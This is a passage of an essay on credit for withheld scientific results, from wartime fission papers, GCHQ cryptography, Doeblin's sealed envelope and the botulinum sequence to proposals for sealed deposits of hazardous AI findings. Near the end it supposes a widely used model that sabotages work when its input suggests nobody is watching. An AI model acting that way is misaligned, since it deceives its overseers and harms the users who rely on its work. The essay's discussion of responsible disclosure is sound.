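Turner's date preserved his priority among specialists. Weart's list of the discoveries behind the atomic bomb credits him with the idea of using reactors to make plutonium. But few other people know his name. His paper appeared eight months after a plutonium bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki, when readers no longer had any use for the prediction.

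### How much did the dates matter to Seaborg's Nobel Prize?

Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951. The preserved dates probably had little to do with the award, so it doesn't prove that a scientist can hide a discovery for five years and still get the highest reward.

Kennedy and Wahl co-wrote both plutonium papers, so they had the same receipt dates as Seaborg, but they got no share of the prize. The Nobel rules would have allowed a third winner. The prize was for discoveries in the chemistry of the elements beyond uranium, and Seaborg and McMillan stood out for their other work. McMillan had published the discovery of neptunium openly in 1940, and by 1951 Seaborg had helped to discover four more of these elements.

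Seaborg also had many witnesses. In 1942 he moved to Chicago, where he led the wartime work on plutonium chemistry. By the end of the war, thousands of people had worked on producing plutonium, and the chemists and physicists among them knew who had discovered it. Many then returned to universities, where they could teach others about the discovery and recommend people for prizes.

No rival had published the discovery of plutonium in the meantime, so the dates were not needed to settle a dispute. They would have mattered more if, for example, a German or Soviet team had announced in 1945 that it had made plutonium in 1942. The case shows that five years of secrecy need not prevent recognition when colleagues already know the work.

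### The French envelopes

Joliot's team began keeping its results secret once France was at war. On 30 October 1939 it deposited a sealed envelope, number 11,620, with the Academy of Sciences. The team had concluded that a uniform mixture of natural uranium and ordinary hydrogen almost certainly could not sustain a chain reaction. In the envelope, it listed three possible solutions: enrich the uranium, separate it from the hydrogen in a regular arrangement, or replace ordinary hydrogen with the heavier form found in heavy water.

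The team's predictions relied on an equation that Kowarski had worked out in September. It gives k, the ratio of neutrons in one generation of the reaction to those in the generation before. If k is 1.05, every 100 neutrons lead to 105 in the next generation, so the reaction grows. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out.

The Academy opened the envelope on 10 August 1948 because Kowarski insisted. Books generally credit the equation to Fermi, and Delime attributes this to the lack of French publications during the war. That can't be the whole explanation, because Fermi's wartime work was secret too. But he had used it to build the world's first reactor, in Chicago in December 1942, and American accounts of the project made him famous for it.

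The French did get practical value from their hidden work. After the war Joliot became the scientific head of the new atomic energy commission, and Kowarski directed the construction of its first reactor. The reactor drew on the team's results from 1939 and 1940 and started in December 1948, only four months after the envelope was opened. Joliot and Kowarski owed their positions to people who knew them and to what they could still do.

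Joliot's later reputation suggests that prompt publication does not guarantee lasting recognition. He published his most important findings of early 1939 promptly, in a leading journal, and Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt that August named him ahead of Fermi and Szilard. In 1950 the French government removed Joliot, a Communist, from his post. Physics Today's *France's Oppenheimer* (2025) calls his name "largely lost to the general US reader".

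Halban and Kowarski made further deposits in England. In November 1940 the physicist Patrick Blackett sent the Royal Society four of their papers from that April. According to the Royal Society's *Letter from Patrick Maynard Stuart Blackett*, the two men wanted the papers officially deposited to establish that they and Joliot had been first, and eventually published with the original dates. More followed, including one from James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, in December 1941. The Society was to keep them sealed "until conditions allow".

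Conditions presumably allowed the envelopes to be opened by the late 1940s, but nobody opened them until 31 May 2007, when the physicist Brian Cox broke the seals at an anniversary event. Halban had died in 1964 and Kowarski in 1979. Virginia Mills's *Nuclear secrets* (2018) describes twelve papers on the parts of a reactor and how to make plutonium from uranium.

These papers had reliable dates and eminent witnesses, and their authors had asked for publication. The important difference from the American papers seems to be that Tate had a list and an issue to fill, and he wrote to the authors. The Royal Society had promised to wait until a condition was met, but nobody was responsible for checking whether it had been.

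### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

The uranium papers had no published rival for most of the time they were hidden. British codemakers weren't so lucky.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this need. In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh compares it to a post office that stocks Bob's open padlocks. Anyone can lock a box with one, but only Bob has the key.

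James Ellis, who worked at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in a secret report in January 1970 that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends the product N to the other person, who raises the message to the power N, divides by N and keeps the remainder. Only someone who knows P and Q can easily reverse this. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT independently invented almost the same method, except that theirs allowed powers other than N. It is called RSA, after their initials.

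A third GCHQ employee, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key by exchanging numbers in public. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method in November 1976.

GCHQ revealed all this in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. It released the papers, including an account by Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, which explains that cryptographers in a closed community usually reveal their secrets only when further secrecy has no benefit. Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

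The evidence is stronger for Cocks's method than for Williamson's key exchange. The report on Cocks's method is more than three years older than RSA, and the two methods clearly match. But the report that Ellis cites for Williamson's key exchange is dated 10 August 1976, only three months before Diffie and Hellman's paper. Ellis writes that Williamson had thought of it much earlier. This is believable because a January 1974 report contains a related but clumsier scheme, but for the key exchange itself readers have to rely on Ellis's memory. GCHQ's dates also come from its own files, with no outside timestamp.

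The engineering institute IEEE recognised the three British inventors' work with its hundredth Milestone award in 2010, according to *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019). But the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, went to Rivest, Shamir and Adleman in 2002 and to Diffie and Hellman in 2015. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier correctly predicted that nobody would start calling RSA "Cocks".

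The public inventors did more with the idea, though one could see the credit they received as unfair to the people who were first. Schneier points out that the British didn't think of digital signatures, and Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* reports that GCHQ judged Cocks's method too expensive to use at the time. Diffie's nomination to an American cryptologic Hall of Honor credits him with creating "an entire new field of scientific inquiry" (US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*). Ellis had the idea six years earlier, but no researcher outside the secret agencies could build on it.

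### Doeblin's notebooks

In early 1940 Wolfgang Doeblin, a young German-born mathematician serving in the French army, was working at the front on an equation that describes how a randomly moving particle spreads out. In February he sent his work to the Academy in Paris for safekeeping, and none of his colleagues knew what it contained. He killed himself in June as German troops approached.

The Academy opened Doeblin's envelope in 2000, with his brother's permission. Doeblin had anticipated part of the theory that the Japanese mathematician Kiyosi Itô developed during the 1940s. Itô's central formula describes how a quantity changes when it depends on something that moves randomly. It later became a basic tool of mathematical finance, and some textbooks now call it the Itô–Doeblin formula. According to Pour la Science, Doeblin received well-deserved recognition from his peers.

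Doeblin earned this recognition for the detailed mathematics in the envelope as well as for its date. Experts could check the mathematics decades later without repeating an experiment, and they had reason to be curious because he had published important work before the war. His family had to wait sixty years for the recognition, and in the meantime everyone who used the theory had learned it from Itô and his successors.

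### Credit inside a closed community

Scientists who work in secret for their whole careers still compete for recognition. "The Death of the Authors of Death" (2003), by the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, describes how they get it at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons. Weapons scientists wrote classified reports, but these circulated narrowly and counted for less than papers do at a university. Reputations depended more on what colleagues had seen someone do and what they told each other. Large teams did much of the work, and outsiders tended to hear of a laboratory's weapon without hearing who had designed it.

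A closed community can give a researcher with a secret result much of what a journal would, because her colleagues can judge and respect the work and her employer can promote her for it. But this standing is hard to take elsewhere. A university that wants to hire her can't read her reports, and her colleagues may say only that she is very good.

Credit passed on by word of mouth can also go to the wrong person. Ellis wrote that people at GCHQ often credited him with Williamson's key exchange because he had described it to them several times, even though he had named Williamson as the inventor. They made this mistake even though a dated report existed. Sakoda lost credit for his model to Schelling in much the same way in the open literature.

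### The missing botulinum sequence

A less drastic approach is to publish a result without its most dangerous part. In 2013 Stephen Arnon and his colleagues at the California Department of Public Health published two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* about a toxin from a baby with botulism. They reported that it was a new type, which they called H, and that existing antitoxins did not work properly against it. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known. Researchers normally put the genetic sequence of a new toxin in a public database, but the team, with the journal's agreement, withheld this one until a treatment became available.

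The researchers didn't have to wait for credit, because they had two dated, peer-reviewed papers under their names that other scientists could cite immediately. Papers like these help a scientist's career far more than a sealed envelope does.

The missing sequence made it harder to check the claim that the toxin was a new type. In 2014 scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published the genome of the bacterium, and in 2015 a team led by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported its own tests. The toxin was a hybrid of the known types A and F, and existing antitoxin against type A neutralised it, so the reason for withholding the sequence had largely disappeared. Many researchers now call the toxin FA or HA, and whether it deserved a new letter is disputed.

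The original team may have been right to be cautious, given what it knew in 2013. But it received credit for finding something exceptionally dangerous while withholding data that would have helped outsiders discover that the danger was smaller than it seemed.

### Comparing the cases

| Hidden result | Period hidden | Who knew | Evidence of the date | What the authors received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
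| Turner's prediction | 1940–46 | Szilard and other fission researchers | Journal's receipt date | Credit from historians |
| Plutonium papers | 1941–46 | Berkeley colleagues, then the bomb project | Journal's receipt dates | A Nobel Prize for two of the four authors, partly for other work |
| French fission envelope | 1939–48 | The team and some French officials | Academy's register | Senior posts, but Fermi usually gets credit for the equation |
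| Halban and Kowarski's British papers | 1940–2007 | British atomic scientists | Royal Society's records | Nothing from the deposits in their lifetimes |
| GCHQ cryptography | 1970–97 | Colleagues in secret agencies | Internal reports | Late honours, while the public inventors' names remain in use |
| Doeblin's mathematics | 1940–2000 | Apparently nobody | Academy's register | Recognition after his death |
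| Botulinum sequence | 2013–14 | The California team and a few others | Published papers | Immediate credit, later qualified |

Nearly all of these authors had a secure date, so having one doesn't explain why some received credit and others didn't. A short delay seems to help, but its effect is hard to isolate. The American uranium papers came out after five or six years because the war had ended and the secret had become famous, and both would have helped their authors regardless of the delay.

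Witnesses to a withheld result matter more if they are free to talk about it. Seaborg's colleagues left a secret project and joined the universities that award scientific credit. Cocks's colleagues knew about his work for 24 years but couldn't tell anyone who might have cited it.

A result's effect on later work may matter most, because people usually credit the source they learned from. Plutonium chemistry grew directly out of Seaborg's hidden papers, so later chemists knew where it had started. Cryptographers learned from Diffie, Hellman and the inventors of RSA, and probability theorists learned from Itô. In both fields the later inventors kept most of the credit even after an earlier document turned up. The earlier discoverers lost much more credit than structural biologists do when a rival beats them by a few months.

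### The cases nobody can count

These examples are a poor sample of withheld results, because each eventually came to light, though some nearly didn't. Mills catalogued the Royal Society's fission papers after an enquiry from Norway, and the letters about the plutonium papers lay in a box that had once stood in an editor's basement. Most of the envelopes at the Academy in Paris have never led to a claim. A scientist who withheld an important result, watched somebody else publish it and could not prove the earlier date would not appear in the table. Withheld results have therefore probably earned less credit than these cases suggest.

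Some researchers may also have kept a dangerous result secret and lost nothing, because nobody else ever found it. They are missing from the known cases too, which makes withholding look riskier than it is. But they can't have received public credit for the result either.

The sample also consists largely of people who worked during a war or whom a government paid to keep secrets. Anderson, the graduate student with the withheld thesis, could go straight into the project that the secrecy protected. A student who withheld a thesis in peacetime would need another employer to value it.

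Even for public-key cryptography, the list of inventors may be incomplete. When GCHQ made its announcement, Schneier noted that outsiders still didn't know whether the NSA had developed the idea before hearing about it from the British or the academics.

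## Could AI researchers withhold hazardous findings without career loss?

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of AI companies, universities and other groups, has listed ways that publication decisions can go wrong when researchers don't coordinate. In one, a researcher withholds a discovery because she worries that people could misuse it, then loses credit because she had no way to register the discovery without publishing it in full.

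Timestamps, escrow and confidential reviewers could give her a way to register it. But they would protect her career only if five things were true:

1. She can date the result without leaking it.
2. Other people can confirm that it is real and important.
3. Somebody will open it, or vouch for it, while that still helps her.
4. Employers, funders and prize-givers will count it.
5. The scheme does not itself add danger.

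Dating the result is the easiest of these. Getting anyone to reward it is probably the hardest.

### Dating the result

Recording a salted hash of the report in the Bitcoin blockchain costs almost nothing and reveals nothing about the report's contents. If the researcher works alone and keeps the file, she will probably need no other evidence of its date.

Claiming credit later is harder for a researcher at an AI company, which probably owns her report. She may not be allowed to take a copy when she leaves, and without the exact file she can't prove that the hash came from her report. The company could lose the file or not want to help a former employee claim credit. A third party could keep an encrypted copy, but the company would have to agree, preferably when it hires her.

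A date also doesn't show how much of the work was hers. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 while testing unreleased AI models, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026). A hiring committee would want to know whether a researcher in that position had the main idea or just gave a capable model a problem. The deposit should therefore include her instructions to the model and a list of who did what, since nobody will be able to reconstruct these reliably ten years later.

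### Confirming that it is real and important

A zero-knowledge proof can show that some findings are real, such as a working attack on a piece of software, but somebody has to read the report to verify a training method or a claim about deception.

Withholding a result may sacrifice little scrutiny, because published AI safety research gets little independent checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten published papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. He judged the papers himself, and with such a small sample the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 percent. Still, two competent referees who reran part of a sealed experiment would check it more thoroughly than many published papers are checked. A published paper keeps one advantage,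 because a sceptic can test it later without anyone's permission.

Much depends on who chooses the referees. Navaie proposes that a committee approve each decision to withhold material. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. They would sign a statement covering five points:

- who could misuse the material, and how
- how likely and how serious the harm is
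- whether removing details or restricting access would be enough
- how much to release now
- when to reconsider

A public log would list the committee's members and the kinds of material withheld. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a committee with at least half its members new to the case would then review it.

Naming the reviewers is a good idea because it puts their reputations at stake. But the committee's job is to decide whether secrecy is justified, and a finding can be dangerous without being good science. If its members also certified the quality of the work, the lead researcher would have to leave the committee, since she would be judging her own work.

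Referees should also describe what they were able to check. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, as the testing organisation METR has done in pilot projects. It argues that readers can judge the findings better if they know what access the evaluators had and what limits they ran into. A referee who reports that he reran two of five experiments but couldn't see the training data is more useful than one who just calls the result sound.

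Referees could come from a pool of experts like the one the Partnership on AI suggested. Its members would sign strict non-disclosure agreements and advise on difficult publication decisions, and researchers who followed their advice might receive a "stamp of approval." A standing group would be easier to trust than referees the author picked for the occasion. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation* that cryptographers set up a new group in late November 2026 amid speculation about AI's ability to break encryption. Other fields with hazardous findings could do the same.

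A result's importance is harder to certify than its truth. Scientists usually learn how important a result is by watching what others do with it. Nobody can use a sealed result, so a referee can only predict its importance. GCHQ's own experts thought Cocks's encryption method was too expensive to use, a few years before outsiders reinvented it and made it famous.

### Vouching in time

A postdoctoral job typically lasts two or three years, and an American university usually decides after about six years whether to give a professor a permanent post. The physicists who withheld their uranium papers waited five or six years for publication, and GCHQ's codemakers waited more than twenty. A young researcher who had to wait that long could easily lose the chance of an academic career.

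Some AI findings will be withheld only briefly. Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers about generative AI, and a delay that short would harm few careers. But if a finding stays hazardous, there may never be a safe time to open the deposit.

A reviewer with access to the sealed report could vouch for the finding in a confidential letter. Universities already ask outside experts for such letters when they hire and promote people. The letter would give the researcher a reputation that she can take to another employer, which weapons scientists often lack.

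The committee would have no way to check the letter, so the reviewer should compare the sealed result with work the committee can read. He could say, for example, that it is better than the researcher's best published paper. He should leave out the subject, because a letter that mentioned a dangerous discovery in protein-design models, for instance, would tell every reader where to look. He should write the assessment when he reads the report and leave a signed copy with the keeper, in case he dies or forgets the details before she needs it.

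Referees tend to be generous in their letters, and one who admires a colleague's restraint may overpraise her science. Two or three independent letters would help, but more people would then know the secret.

### Who would count it?

At least one large evaluator already accepts research that the public can't see. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) grades research at British universities, and the government's funding bodies use the grades to distribute grants. Under the REF 2029 rules (2025), a university can submit a confidential report that its researchers produced for a company, a government body or another sponsor, if the sponsor agrees. The assessors work under a confidentiality agreement, and the university can name any with a conflict of interest. REF leaves the report off its published list and destroys its copy after the assessment.

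Separate guidance from REF 2029 (2025) covers classified case studies, in which universities describe their research's effects outside academia. Assessors with security clearance would read these, and REF wants enough cleared assessors to keep grading consistent between classified and open work. It was still working out the procedure with the government when it issued the guidance.

Under the scheme, an evaluator can give a hidden result the same grade as a published one, but this would help only some researchers with hazardous findings. The scheme covers reports filed with a sponsor, so a hash or an envelope that an author deposited on her own initiative wouldn't qualify. It grades departments, so the author benefits only if her university rewards her for contributing. It also excludes work written solely by doctoral students, who have the least published work to rely on instead.

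Evidence from companies is mixed. After DeepMind tightened its publication rules, a researcher told the Financial Times that not being allowed to publish was "a career killer", according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Zeki Data figures reported in Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) show that DeepMind has since become less successful at recruiting. Its share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. It now hires about two such people for each one who leaves, down from about twelve.

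Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have contributed. Current and former staff also mentioned rivals' cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public, so it is hard to say how much the rules mattered.

The same figures are evidence that secrecy does not ruin careers in industry. Of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, 60 percent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. These companies hired them regardless of what DeepMind had stopped them from publishing. But many had established their reputations earlier, when publishing was easier. The data also come from public information about people in technical jobs, so they may miss those who never became known.

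Nicholas Carlini's career shows how much an existing reputation helps. Carlini (2025) recalled in *Career Update* that Google Brain was a dream job when he joined in 2018 because he could do research in an open environment. He left for Anthropic in 2025, and a year later he was first author of the report that withheld 15 sets of vulnerability details and published hashes of them. Other experts already knew his work, so they had good reason to believe the hashes corresponded to real findings, whereas a doctoral student who posted 15 hashes would probably get no response.

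### What withholding would earn

A simple calculation shows which findings a scheme like this would reward. Let V be the credit the researcher would get from publishing now, and q the chance that a rival publishes the same result before her next evaluation. If that happens, she opens her deposit and keeps a share s of V. If it doesn't, she gets a share r for the unopened deposit. On average, withholding earns her

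V[qs + (1 − q)r]

As an illustration, suppose that q is 0.5, s is 0.5 and r is 0.1. She can expect

V[0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1] = 0.30V

so by withholding she gives up 70 percent of the credit. These numbers are invented, although a value of 0.5 for s is roughly in line with Hill and Stein's finding that papers eight months behind the winner lost about half their citations.

The result changes a great deal with the chance of rediscovery and with the credit for an unopened deposit:

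| Chance that a rival publishes | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.46V | 0.50V | 0.53V |
| 50% | 0.30V | 0.50V | 0.65V |
| 10% | 0.14V | 0.50V | 0.77V |

When r is 0.1, the researcher earns least for the finding that others are least likely to make, even though that is the finding she should be most strongly encouraged to withhold. If a rival has a 10 percent chance of publishing the method, her silence will probably keep it out of circulation at least until her evaluation, whereas at 90 percent her silence usually only delays publication.

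Worse, whenever s is greater than r, she gains if a rival rediscovers her secret result, and she can make that more likely by dropping hints. If a rumour that she has solved the problem raises the chance of rediscovery from 10 to 50 percent, her expected credit rises from 0.14V to 0.30V. She could start such a rumour without meaning any harm, just by talking a little too freely at a conference.

Raising r to equal s removes this temptation, because she then earns the same whether or not a rival publishes. Raising it further would reward her most for the findings that stay secret longest, which seems desirable, but it would also reward people for creating hazards. Suppose r is 0.8 and a researcher looks for an obscure way to make a model design toxins, finds one and seals it. She can expect 0.77V. If a harmless project would earn her 0.6V, the hazardous one is better for her career, even though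 the world gains nothing from it and has one more dangerous file to protect.

Evaluators could reduce this problem by counting only hazards that a researcher came across while testing defences or during work approved for another purpose. They could also give credit for the first clear evidence of a hazard but not for making the method work better, since that would reward a researcher for continuing when she ought to stop.

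Prizes for restraint would also raise r, but only slightly on average. If one depositor in fifty won a prize worth as much as V, r would rise by 0.02. A prize might do more by persuading hiring committees that restraint is admirable. Its organizers would have to avoid identifying people who still hold a dangerous secret, since criminals or governments might try to force it out of them. The nearest thing to such a prize is the Future of Life Award. It was first given in 2017, almost twenty years after the death of its recipient, Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962.

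Researchers who withhold a finding can earn recognition sooner if the public already knows it exists. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the largest version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) describes how Connor Leahy, working independently, built his own version and planned to release it, but decided not to in order to help establish a norm of responsible release. He could discuss this openly because OpenAI had already announced that such a model existed. His restraint may not have helped his career, but it doesn't seem to have hurt it, since he later led the AI company Conjecture.

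### Could the scheme add danger?

A private hash of a finding adds almost no danger. The risk comes from telling people about the finding so that they can reward it.

A secret shared with three referees and two keepers would be fairly safe. If each person has a 99 percent chance of keeping it, the chance that all five keep it is about 95 percent. The 99 percent is the most optimistic figure in Conjecture's secrecy policy. But if the researcher applied for ten jobs and each employer sent two new experts to read the report, 25 people would know, and the chance would fall to about 78 percent. Employers would therefore have to rely on the original referees' letters.

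A referee who publicly praised a sealed finding, even vaguely, could easily start rumours about it. For two weeks in November 2026, people speculated that an AI model had broken important encryption, and some falsely claimed that it had broken RSA. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted about having seen a "very significant" result, but said it did not concern RSA. The four papers Anthropic then published posed no immediate threat. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early talk came from a misreading of Scott Aaronson, who had said that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". Public praise could also prompt rivals to search for the finding, as Gidney thinks Google's announcement did.

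This creates a conflict between secrecy and accountability. Conjecture considers it hazardous even for outsiders to learn that the company is interested in a published technique for training networks faster. Ideally, people who don't need to know about its secret projects wouldn't learn how many there are, either. Anyone reading Navaie's public log would learn that a secret exists and roughly what kind of material it contains.

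As a reasonable compromise, each institution could publish annually the number of findings it has withheld and the names of the reviewers, without linking either to a subject. Outsiders could notice if a company suddenly withheld ten times as many findings as before, and rivals would learn very little. A small laboratory with one project would need to combine its total with those of other laboratories.

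### An excuse to hoard safety research

Companies could also misuse the scheme by exaggerating a danger to justify secrecy that serves their own interests, which Crootof calls the "pretext problem".

Companies have plausible motives for hoarding safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests a company might want to be known as the only safe one. It might also hide a safety technique it considers too expensive to use, or avoid drawing attention to a problem it can't solve. A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the essay's author that it was much harder to publish a paper there about a problem without a solution. ITdaily reports that DeepMind blocked some papers revealing weaknesses in other companies' AI systems because it didn't want to seem hostile.

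It is unclear how often AI safety research is withheld. The essay quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk. It also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who met resistance on several projects. A senior researcher at Anthropic said colleagues were "generally very free to publish things". The author thinks ordinary reasons, such as lack of time, probably explain most unpublished safety work.

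A system of sealed credit could make companies more likely to hoard results. At present, a researcher whose employer blocks her paper loses credit she cares about, so she has a reason to argue or resign. If the company could offer her a sealed deposit, a certificate and a promotion instead, she would have much less reason to object, and one of the few pressures on companies to be open would be gone.

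Crootof responds to the pretext problem by saying that companies can explain what a system does and why they are holding something back, so that others can criticise weak excuses. This worked fairly well for GPT-2, which people could discuss in detail, but it works badly when even the subject of a finding is secret.

A better reply is that researchers can keep a finding from the public without keeping it from everyone. After the AI companies privately warned of the cryptographic weaknesses, the NSA called for an immediate move to newer encryption (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*), and attackers didn't get the method.

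Companies also have a channel for warning each other. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a March 2025 agreement by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. It isn't clear how binding the agreement is, and it doesn't seem to cover techniques for making models safer. That is a serious gap, because companies would be most tempted to keep those techniques to themselves.

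Fear of liability could also stop companies from reporting what they know. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where participants suggested legal protection for those who report risks. They also supported giving trusted technical bodies more detail than the public gets.

Private warnings work only if somebody can act on them. The Partnership on AI points out that someone is usually responsible for fixing a software flaw, but nobody is responsible for people's inability to spot a convincing fake video. If researchers find that a company's model is dangerous, telling only that company achieves little.

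Evaluators could refuse to give credit for a deposit until an outside reviewer confirmed that the warning had reached somebody who could act on it and who didn't answer to the company. A researcher who wanted credit would then have to press her employer to pass the warning on, which would restore some of the pressure for openness that sealed credit takes away. The reviewer would have to be independent of the company. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an outside organisation could eventually manage the review boards they propose for AI labs, but for this purpose it would have to manage them from the beginning.

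### Four kinds of finding

How well the scheme works depends on what the researcher has found:

| Finding | Who can confirm it | When it can open | Likely credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw with a repair coming | Often a computer | Usually within months | Nearly all, slightly late |
| A capability method that others will soon find | Referees who can run it | When a rival publishes | Perhaps half, more if she is ready |
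| A lasting hazard with no defence | A few trusted readers | Perhaps never | Whatever an unopened deposit earns |
| Evidence that a model behaves dangerously | Outside testers with access | At once, without the riskiest details | Nearly all, for a redacted paper |

Withholding a finding is easiest when it is a flaw that will be repaired, because security researchers already usually hold back details while a fix is prepared. By November 2026, the findings in Anthropic's vulnerability ledger had led to 230 entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, and 503 advisories on GitHub. Each entry is dated and public, and a researcher can list it on her CV. The main problem is slow repair. Developers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, so a disclosure deadline protects the researcher's credit as well as the public.

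Suppose she has found a cheaper way to train powerful models and thinks a rival has a 90 percent chance of publishing it before her next evaluation. Her expected credit in the illustration is 0.46V, nearly all of it from opening her deposit after the rival publishes. She can best improve this by raising s. Hill and Stein found that papers released within a month of the winner's lost no citations, so she should have a finished paper ready to submit on the day the rival's appears. If this raised s from 0.5 to 0.9, her expected credit would rise to 0.82V. Journals could help by promising not to reject such a paper for being second if a timestamp showed that she had finished it first.

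A lasting hazard with no defence is the hardest case. If a rival has only a 10 percent chance of finding it, the researcher who withholds it can expect 0.14V, and a higher reward might encourage people to look for more hazards. It may be better to compensate her for lost time than for the importance of her finding. Universities commonly give extra time before a tenure decision to professors who have a child or become seriously ill. They could do the same for someone who spent a year on a project and then had to seal it. Referees would need to confirm only that the work was real, that the hazard was serious and that she stopped when she recognised it. A more dangerous discovery would earn her no more time, so she would have little reason to seek one out. Szilard's proposed fund for physicists who withheld their papers had a similar purpose.

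Extra time would not make up for losing a famous discovery. A senior professor can probably bear that loss, but a doctoral student could miss out on the job that would have started her career. Employers who want students to be willing to withhold hazardous findings should promise them the extra time before they begin.

Evidence that a model behaves dangerously should rarely stay sealed. Suppose she finds that a widely used model sabotages work when its input suggests nobody is watching. People who use the model need to know, and the warning can usually leave out the exact prompts. Navaie would let her publish the result without sensitive details and share those details with approved researchers who could try to replicate it. She would get a normal paper and most of the normal credit. Independent testing matters because, as with the botulinum toxin, withholding details could hide that the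 danger is smaller than she thinks.

If her employer won't let her publish even that much, she should take the evidence to an outside evaluator or a regulator, ideally with legal protection. A timestamped copy would still be useful, more to show when the company knew than to establish her priority.
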